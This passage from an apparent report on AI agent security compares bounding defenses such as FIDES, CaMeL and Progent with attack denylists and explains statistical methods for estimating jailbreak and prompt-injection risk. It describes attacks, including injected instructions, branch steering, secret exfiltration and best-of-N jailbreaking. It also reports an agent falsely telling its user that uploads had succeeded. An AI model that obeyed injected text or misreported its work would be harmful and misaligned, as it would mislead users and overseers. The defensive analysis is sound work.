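The second policy solves the firm's problem with new customers. The agent may answer a stranger from the price list, but it can send messages derived from a bank statement, even paraphrases, only to the owner and the bookkeeper. A stranger could still mislead it into quoting the wrong price. The first policy would prevent that too, but it would also block every reply the agent writes after reading a stranger's message.

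Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input a language model used, so as a precaution its output inherits the labels of everything it has read. After reading one untrusted email, an ordinary agent could no longer take any action that requires trusted data. FIDES avoids much of this restriction by storing untrusted data in variables that the planning model cannot see. Unlike CaMeL, it chooses its actions one at a time, and the planning model can still see trusted results.

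Some tasks cannot be planned without looking at untrusted data. If the firm's owner asks the agent to add a calendar entry when an email requests a meeting, the agent has to find out whether one does. FIDES can handle this in four steps:

1. The agent fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
2. An isolated model reads it and may answer only yes or no to the question of whether it requests a meeting.
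3. The planning model sees this answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and the names into another variable.
4. The agent creates the calendar entry from that variable.

The attacker can influence only one bit of the planning model's input, which is too little to carry an instruction. The firm has to make an exception in its policy for these one-bit answers, since they come from untrusted data. The attacker can also choose the details of the appointment, so the exception is sensible only if a false appointment does little harm.

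Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without restricting answers in this way. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. When they enforced their policies, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent. Zero here means that no attack broke the policies. It excludes a few cases that the benchmark counted as successes, including actions that the policies allowed and attacks that only altered text.

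The policies alone stopped the attacks, and the rest of FIDES mainly recovers some of the utility lost by enforcing them. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
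| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The policies halved the ordinary agent's average utility, and FIDES recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. But a better model cannot recover all of the loss, because in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Many banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policies exist to stop untrusted files from directing the agent's actions.

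FIDES guarantees that secret data does not flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it, but they can still infer something about it from the agent's choices. If the agent emails a supplier only when the firm's bank balance is low, the supplier learns something about the balance from receiving an email. Preventing such inferences would require blocking nearly every visible action after the agent has read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

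### Telling a bound from a denylist

A product can check every tool call and still be an enumerating defense. Many coding agents have a tool that runs commands on a computer, and a developer might use regular expressions to forbid the dangerous ones. Like a list of malicious phrases, these expressions cover only what the developer thought of, and there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file. Yang's rule layer also checked agents' actions and missed some dangerous ones.

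We can tell whether a defense limits the agent or only enumerates attacks by assuming that the attacker fully controls the model and can request any tool call in any form, then working out what can still happen. If the agent can only read new mail and write one file, the attacker can cause only a false or missing report, and we can conclude this without predicting what the attacker will write. If the outcome depends on whether the attacker finds a command that the rules overlooked, the defense only enumerates attacks.

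*Bounded Agents* (2026) builds this assumption into an experiment on AgentDojo. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have followed an injection. Some of these attacks fail even with no defense, for example because the agent has not yet fetched the data the attacker wants. A tester should therefore compare the defended agent with an undefended one in the same test.

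Regular expressions can also be part of a bound. A rule that allows email only to addresses ending in the firm's own domain blocks every other address, while a rule that forbids email to certain domains lets every other address through. Progent can express both kinds of rule, so using it doesn't guarantee a useful bound, because somebody could allow every call and then forbid a few.

Default deny is not enough either if one of the permitted tools can do almost anything. An allowlist with a single entry, "run any command", blocks very little. Application allowlisting had the same gap when it permitted Word, because Word could run the small programs inside documents. As with detectors, the number of rules doesn't measure protection, since one rule that allows access only to a single folder may restrict an agent more than 500 rules that forbid particular commands.

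### What companies and public bodies have adopted

Since 2025, several large developers and at least one government agency have recommended limiting agents in this way. The advice appears in Meta's Rule of Two, David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and OpenAI's guide. OpenAI tells companies to assume that anything an agent reads is untrusted, to restrict the agent's authority to its assigned task, and to enforce those limits outside the model.

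In its guide, OpenAI also asks companies to estimate an agent's "effective blast radius", the harm that remains possible with the controls in place. This is close to the size of the harm in the definition of residual risk. In one of the guide's examples, a coding agent fixing a bug finds instructions in the project to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The project's rules block both changes. The agent can propose a fix but cannot merge it, so it might waste time or suggest something harmful without affecting the live product.

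This is advice, and it doesn't show how many products follow it. Google calls its own framework for agent security "aspirational", according to Willison (2025) in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*. The repairs companies have made to their products are better evidence. In his post on the trifecta, Willison lists data-theft attacks that researchers reported against well over a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data could leave. Closing a route limits the agent whatever the next attack contains, but a vendor that does so only after somebody reports the route is working from a list of known routes and may have left others open.

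Vendors also can't control which tools their customers combine. The Model Context Protocol makes it easy to connect an agent to one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages. Each may be reasonable alone, but the user may not notice that together they complete the trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

Meta concedes that its rule will not fit some of the most popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether other AI systems could approve actions instead. If they did, the safety of an agent with all three properties would again depend on a model recognising an attack.

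## What risk remains when an agent's actions are limited?

An attacker who can't make an agent exceed its limits may still do harm within them. The limits may also be badly written, or part of the system may fail to enforce them. Researchers have tested bounding defenses less than detectors, but several studies from 2026 show where harm can still occur.

### Secrets sent to an approved service

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a coding agent that sometimes has to upload a status report. Its sandbox has no network connection, so a program outside the sandbox, called a mediator, sends approved requests for it. An attacker plants text in a file the agent reads, such as an instruction to add a secret to an upload.

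The main experiments consisted of 410 runs, 110 in a pilot and 300 on a larger set of tasks. A run counted as harmful if a secret left the system, the agent contacted an unapproved service, or a protected file changed. Singh and Srinivasa checked the files and the uploads that arrived, and did not rely on the defenses' own logs.

| Defense | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
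|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 |
| Guard on tool calls | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 |
| Strict sandbox | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 |

The strict sandbox had no observed harm, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. The mediator restored all the legitimate uploads but also let secrets out, because it checked only where a request was going. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". A firm that lets its agent email only one supplier has the same problem if the attacker can read that supplier's mail.

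The check for secrets blocked any upload containing a complete line from a file of secrets. In the larger set, one attack got past it in both runs because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate test, encoded secrets also got past it. The check is a denylist because it blocks only the forms of a secret that someone anticipated.

An allowlist for the contents worked better, but only after a correction. The mediator first accepted only exact copies of a fixed public message. This blocked both attacks and both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written its line breaks differently than the rule expected. After each of the four refusals, the agent told the user that the upload had succeeded. A more tolerant rule let both legitimate uploads through and still blocked both attacks. But few agents have only one correct message to send, and the small firm's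 agent has to write a different reply to each customer.

Singh and Srinivasa tested one open model on tasks they wrote themselves, used attacks that didn't adapt, and ran each task only twice per defense. The pilot's 6/8 reflects one upload task that failed both times. Even 0 harmful runs out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to 8% on these tasks. The mediator was part of their own test software. Their results show that this combination of defenses can fail, but not how often it fails in real products.

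### Three gaps in information-flow designs

CaMeL and FIDES could stop some of these leaks because they label each piece of data with who may read it. But such designs have gaps too.

The first remaining risk is that untrusted data can determine which permitted action the agent takes. CaMeL's privileged model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives, but the program can contain conditions that depend on that data. Suppose the firm's owner asks the agent to pay an invoice if the delivery note has arrived, and otherwise to send the supplier a reminder. A forged delivery note would then trigger the payment without changing the program.

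*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a fake button can mislead the model that reads the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) explains the gap as the difference between two guarantees. Control-flow integrity means that every action belongs to the authorised plan. Data-flow integrity also prevents untrusted data from determining which branch the agent takes or setting security-critical details, such as a recipient. The stricter FIDES policy would block the payment because the decision depends on untrusted data, but it would also block the payment when the delivery note is genuine.

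The second gap is that labels can miss a dependency. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show how this happens in CaMeL when a program skips a step. In a simplified version of their example:

1. A program starts with a public note that the firm's bank balance is high.
2. If the balance is low, the program changes the note, and CaMeL labels the new note as secret.
3. If the balance is high, the program skips this step, and the note keeps its public label.
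4. A later step sends an email only if the note still reads "high". CaMeL allows the email because the note is labelled public, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

The third gap is that CaMeL runs its programs in an ordinary loop that retries after a failure, and it doesn't track information that passes through this loop. If a policy blocks an attempt only when a secret has a certain property, the failure reveals whether the secret has that property. Most information-flow systems tolerate one such leak, but a retry loop can produce many. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no results are enough to identify it (2¹⁴ = 16,384).

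The second and third gaps are probably hard to exploit, because an attack needs a program with a suitable structure, and the model that writes the program never sees the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues nevertheless built an alternative that labels every value at every step. They have computer-checked proofs that secret or untrusted inputs cannot affect protected outputs, except through whether a program finishes and through explicitly allowed exceptions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks, which halve CaMeL's utility when switched on.

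### Secure agents that are insecure together

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

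The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their programs. The coordinator then included the summary, which contained the injected instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the instruction and sent the applicants' data to the attacker as well.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by keeping instructions and data separate and passing the labels along when one agent calls another. They tested the fix on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the fix. But the attacks were not tailored to the defense, and one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without any defense. The fix still allows branch steering.

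On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the fix lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and less than 1 point.

### Bounding defenses against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues did not include defenses that fix the agent's plan in advance in their adaptive tests. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warned in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that confidence in defenses outside the model rested mainly on static benchmarks. The same kind of evidence had made the 12 broken defenses look strong. Some developers, including Progent's, had tried adaptive attacks on their own systems, but nobody had tested these defenses as a class in a standard, independent way.

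Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, with a small open model in three AgentDojo environments. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their adaptive attack targeted the language model that updates Progent's rules and presented the malicious action as a routine step. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

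This is weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attackers, for several reasons:

- An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one was probably a poor attack. The researchers suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey.
- They used a single handwritten template and did not optimise it.
- They did not try an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed.
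- In one of the three environments, attacks never succeeded even without a defense, so the results there can't show whether Progent helps.
- With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its legitimate tasks under attack, down from 45%. Attacks may fail partly because the agent gets less done.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) reports a larger test of ten defenses. A language model tried six times to improve each attack, after seeing how often earlier versions had worked. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter, from 0% to 28.0%. The adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, about as often as the static ones, and 52.4% of the time without a defense. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

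These results are better evidence that limits on actions still work when attackers rephrase their attacks, though six attempts are few. They also show how a defense can look secure by preventing useful work. When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, Progent often allows only tools that read, which stops both the attack and the task. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7% to 6.7%, while 12.7% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL would have needed many new policies. They cite an earlier evaluation on AgentDyn in which no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL also completed no tasks.

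### Rules that are wrong or too broad

Even a perfectly enforced rule may permit harmful actions. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested attacks that corrupt a task the agent is supposed to do. In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a buyer's complaint and base the refund on the order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that would raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so a rule that permits the tool doesn't prevent the overpayment.

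Across 90 such cases and five models, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defense and 15.4% with Progent. For two of the models, Progent blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents attempted. CaMeL reduced the success rate to 1.3%, but its agents completed only 13.3% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defense. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. The refund amount would then have to come from the order record, but someone would need to write such a rule for every important value.

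Labels can be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that if the firm's owner pastes a stranger's message into a request, the system will treat it as trusted. Some sensible rules are also hard to write. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's policies are checked against one tool call at a time, so they cannot naturally express requirements about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to resolve every incident ticket before it finishes.

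Limiting an agent's actions may also add little security when the agent works mainly by running commands. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to such agents and found no measurable security gain from either. They caution that this result applies to their adaptations, not to every version of the two systems.

### Users who approve everything

Designers often have the agent ask the user to approve doubtful actions, which works only if the user considers each request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

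Users who approve an agent's actions automatically aren't always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been supervising the work as a whole instead of each step. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, so developers shouldn't treat it as evidence of trust.

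Attackers can exploit approvers' fatigue by triggering many approval requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated this attack, which always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited. With limits, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against the better designs. The approvers were simulated, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how people behave.

In the same study, ordinary AgentDojo tasks needed an average of 0.75 approvals each. If the small firm's agent did 20 such tasks a day, the owner would see 15 requests a day, or about 5,500 a year. That is roughly 110 harmless requests for each of the 50 attacks a year assumed in the estimate of the firm's residual risk.

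Systems can ask for permission less often, for example by having the user approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among several ways to reduce user fatigue, but warns that another, a permanent "always allow" setting, silently widens what the agent may do. Rules written in advance also may not fit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out.

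### False content that misleads the user

An agent that can only read mail and write a report can still deceive its user. A stranger's message might get it to report falsely that a supplier has changed its bank account. The user might then pay the wrong person, even though the agent has taken no forbidden action. Narisetty and colleagues observe that controls on actions do not prevent such harms, and that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude them from its goals.

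This changes the earlier estimate of the firm's residual risk. After the firm removed the send tool and dropped the scanner, five attacks a year succeeded, each spoiling a report at a cost of $500, for an expected loss of $2,500. Suppose that one false report in 20 also leads the owner to make a wrong payment of $20,000. This adds $1,000 to the average harm, so the expected loss becomes

50 × 0.10 × ($500 + $1,000) = $7,500 a year

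That is well below the $20,000 the firm expected to lose with the send tool and the scanner, but it is three times the estimate that left out what the owner does with the report. The firm could reduce this loss without changing the agent by confirming every change of bank details by phone.

### When the text itself is the harm

Limiting permissions helps even less against jailbreaks, because the harm comes from the answer itself and there is no tool call to block. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the user can still order the chemicals even if the chatbot has no tools to do so.

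A developer can restrict a capable model to certain users, such as institutions whose identity it has checked. This mainly lowers N, the number of attempts in the formula for residual risk, because fewer attackers can try. The chance that each attempt succeeds may stay the same, and an attacker with a stolen account gets around the restriction. Restricting access also shuts out legitimate users, as happened when the US government ordered access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended after a jailbreak.

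A developer can also restrict the form of the answer. A support chatbot that can only choose among 32 replies written by staff cannot return a chemical recipe, whatever the user types. Each reply carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. FIDES uses the same principle when it lets an isolated model answer only yes or no about a stranger's email. Garby and colleagues find the principle defensible, but point out that in a given run a reviewer can't tell whether a value that passed this way was a harmless exception or a leak.

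The limit applies to each answer separately, so a hundred answers could carry up to 500 bits. If the chatbot has access to secrets, the developer should limit the number of questions as well. A short answer can also be harmful if it is wrong, such as a "yes" when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. A chatbot that has to write essays or code cannot work with 32 fixed replies, so its developer still has to rely on the model's training and on classifiers to recognise harmful requests and answers.

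## How can the chance of a successful attack be estimated from tests?

When a developer can't make a harm impossible, it helps to know how likely the harm is. Residual risk is N × p × h, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm of a success. The small firm can work out h from what its agent can do, but it can only guess N. Tests can provide evidence about p, though this evidence is often weaker than it looks.

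### When every test attack fails

Suppose a tester makes n attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit for p, statisticians look for the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

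p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 attempted attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a successful attack is about 1%, because with a higher chance, at least one attack would succeed in more than 95% of such tests. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The limit depends on the size of the test as well as on the defense, so even a perfect defense gets a limit of 26% after ten attempts.

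If a stranger sends the firm 50 messages a year and each leak costs $20,000, a p of 1% means an expected loss of $10,000 a year. 300 clean attempts can't rule that out. To lower the upper limit on the expected loss to $500 a year, the firm would need 6,000 clean attempts. Removing the send tool also reduces the testing needed, because a successful attack then costs an average of only $1,500, and 300 clean attempts limit the expected loss to $750 a year.

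In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, none of 240 attacks led to an unsafe action when a policy gate was in place, while the undefended model acted unsafely in 82.5% of cases. The paper gives an upper limit of 1.58% for the rate of unsafe actions with the gate. The rule of three gives 1.25% because it uses a different formula for the interval.

The attempts also have to be independent, and test cases often overlap. AgentDojo's 629 test cases, for example, share only 27 attacker goals. If a defense stops all 629, the rule of three gives a limit of about 0.5%. If the outcome depended only on the attacker's goal, the test would contain just 27 independent attempts, and the limit would be about 11%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) similarly says that repeated attempts count only if they are "genuinely different attempts". Sending the same text 300 times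 to a system that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends checking how many different responses the attempts produced.

Testers also need a way to judge which attacks succeeded. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) says that researchers often leave this to a language model, which an attack may fool along with the defense. In the extreme case, a developer could use the same model as both filter and grader, and the defense would get a perfect score by definition. False positives also matter when successes are rare. In a test with 10,000 attempts, a grader that misjudges 0.1% of harmless answers reports about ten false successes.

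### A thousand attempts

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

If the stranger sends 50 messages a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. A defense that stops all but 1% of attacks therefore offers little protection against somebody who can keep trying.

But a test can also produce a 1% success rate because the attack always works on 1% of the tasks and never works on the rest. In that case, repeating the attack on the same task doesn't change the chance of success. The table gives the chance that an attacker attempting one particular task succeeds at least once.

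| Attempts | Every task has a 1% chance per attempt | 1% of tasks always fall, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% |

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time overall might have a 1% chance on every task, or it might always work on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. A tester who tries 10,000 tasks once each will see about 100 successes either way and can't tell the two cases apart. Trying 100 tasks 100 times each would distinguish them. The attack would succeed at least once on about 63 tasks in the first case, but on only about one task in the second, where it would succeed every time.

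The attacker's goal also matters. Someone who will settle for any task can try many until they find a vulnerable one, so the right-hand column is reassuring only against an attacker with a fixed goal.

### Attacks nobody has seen yet

Tests usually find some successful attacks, which the developer then fixes. What remains is the chance that the next attempt succeeds in a way nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that have turned up exactly once:

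chance that the next attempt is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of attempts so far and f₁ is the number of types seen once. To understand why this works, take a type that has a chance q of turning up in any one attempt. The chance that it turns up exactly once in n attempts is

n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that it stays hidden for n attempts and then turns up in the next one is

q × (1 − q)ⁿ

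When q is small, dividing the first expression by n gives almost exactly the second. The same holds for the sums over all types, including unknown ones.

Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts against the firm's agent and sort the successful ones by the weakness they used. Twelve weaknesses appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new weakness is then 12/10,000, or 0.12%. If the developer has completely fixed every weakness found so far, 0.12% is also an estimate of p for attempts like those in the test.

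The formula does not include the total number of types found. One developer might have written patterns for 40 types of attack and another for 400, but if each saw 12 types exactly once in 10,000 attempts, their estimates are the same. The estimate does depend on how finely the testers divide the types, since splitting one type into several can create more types that appear only once.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme borrowed the method from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species they have missed, and counted the different paths that inputs take through the software instead of species. A new bug of the kind the test can detect would show up as a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug.

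In one test of an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had turned up only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had turned up just once, and the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes at either time, so the crash count did not reflect this ninefold drop.

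The estimate can be much too high if new things tend to turn up together. In an example from Lee and Böhme (2025), *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, one input reaches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time, and the formula gives a "probability" of more than 10. Their remedy is to count the inputs that contain something seen only once, rather than the things themselves. On real software, this reduced the typical error to a fifth. By the same logic, a tester should count an attack that exploits five new weaknesses as one attempt.

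### Attackers who learn

Both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. Many fuzzers violate this assumption because they keep the inputs that reached new code and build on them, which raises the chance of finding a particular error over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low for such fuzzers, although Böhme's first experiments had suggested that they were still reasonably accurate. An engineer who trusts these estimates may stop testing far too early. The paper proposes new estimators that correct for the underestimation.

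Suppose an attack needs three details to be right, and a random guess at each has a 1% chance. An attacker who guesses all three afresh each time succeeds on average once in a million attempts. If the agent's replies reveal which guesses were right, the attacker can find the details one at a time and needs about 300 attempts on average. A tester who made 10,000 random attempts would almost certainly see no success and would put the upper limit on the chance of success per attempt at 0.03%. That limit is correct for random guessers, but the firm can learn very little from it about an attacker who reads the replies. Real attackers did learn from replies in the contests run by Jain and colleagues.

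One solution is to treat a whole campaign as a single trial. The firm could hire 20 independent teams and give each a month to learn and adapt. If all of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a similar team would succeed within a month is about 14%. This is more relevant than a limit of 0.03% per random attempt, but it is a much weaker guarantee and takes 20 team-months of work.

### From 100 attempts to 10,000

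In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how attack success grows with the number of attempts. They sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if at least one version got a harmful answer.

A single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 100 attempts the share of requests broken was 41%, and after 10,000 it was 78%. On GPT-4o the final figure was 89%. These models date from 2024, so the rates say little about current ones, but the shape of the curve may be more durable. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law:

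−ln(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

ASR is the share of requests broken within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to the two Sonnet figures has a b of about 0.28 and predicts an ASR of 88% after 100,000 attempts. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the ASR after 10,000 (or 7,200 for images and audio), they were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They consistently underestimated the ASR for the models that turned out to be easiest to break, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

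If every request had been equally hard, success would have risen much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slower rise to large differences in difficulty between requests. For any single request, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially, as in the 1% example. But while easy requests succeed early, a small number of very hard ones slow the rise in the average success rate for a long time. One version of Llama 3 did not follow a power law, and they found that it lacked such hard requests, since every request succeeded within the available attempts.

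Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They try each request n times, estimate how difficulty varies between requests, and summarise the share of very hard ones in a number α. The share of requests that survive N attempts is then approximately

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

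For example, if an attack succeeds on half the requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, it should succeed on about 75% within 1,000 attempts and 87% within 10,000. Feng and colleagues predicted the results of 1,000 attempts from 100 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it after 15, so a tester who compared only single attempts would have misjudged which was the greater threat.

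The power law is probably not exact. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. A statistical model with five fitted parameters, based on the physics of particles crossing barriers, predicted the chance of success after 10,000 attempts from tests with 100. Biroli tested it only on small open language models, and it doesn't cover attacks that build on earlier attempts.

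These curves all eventually approach 100%, because the formulas assume that every request has some chance of success. The data can't confirm that assumption. A test with 100 attempts per request can't distinguish a request that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts from one that never succeeds.

Chance also makes it hard to tell whether a fix worked. When Hughes and colleagues repeated altered requests that had worked, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful. A developer who retries such an attack once after a fix and sees it fail has therefore learned almost nothing, since it would have failed about 80% of the time anyway. The developer would need to see at least 14 failures in a row, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the fix had no effect.

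### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test. Instead of recording only whether a query produced a harmful answer, they estimated the probability that it would. A query that has never caused a failure can still have a measurable chance of causing one. Their method works as follows:

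1. For each test query, estimate p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln p by a third of its current value. The riskiest query in 10,000 should therefore have a chance of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

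Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries was too low in 72%.

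An estimate that is off by a factor of ten could put a 5% failure rate at 50%, which is a large error. For a failure that might happen once in a million answers or once in ten million, an estimate with the same factor of error may be good enough to decide whether to investigate further.

Small risks can also add up across many queries, even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, but with 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

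The method has clear weaknesses. The line depends on only ten queries, so an unusual sample can shift it a lot. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than generating and checking thousands of full answers. Most importantly, Jones and colleagues assumed that people would send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

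### Effort to the first success

Success rates are hard to compare when one attacker makes ten attempts and another makes 10,000. Measuring the attacker's effort avoids this problem. Engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails, but a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a break-in. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead of time. For language models, testers mostly measure effort in queries, money or expert hours.

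Queries are the easiest to count. If k of M recorded attempts succeeded and the order was random, the average position of the first success is (M + 1)/(k + 1). With 4 successes in 100 attempts, that is about 20. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median of this figure over the harmful requests that succeeded at least once. That median doesn't show whether a defense stopped most requests completely, so testers should also report how many requests never succeeded.

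An attack's cost in dollars is easier to compare with what an attacker stands to gain. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o and succeeded on half the requests. Better attacks can quickly make such figures out of date. When they combined their method with another known technique, the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of the requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274.

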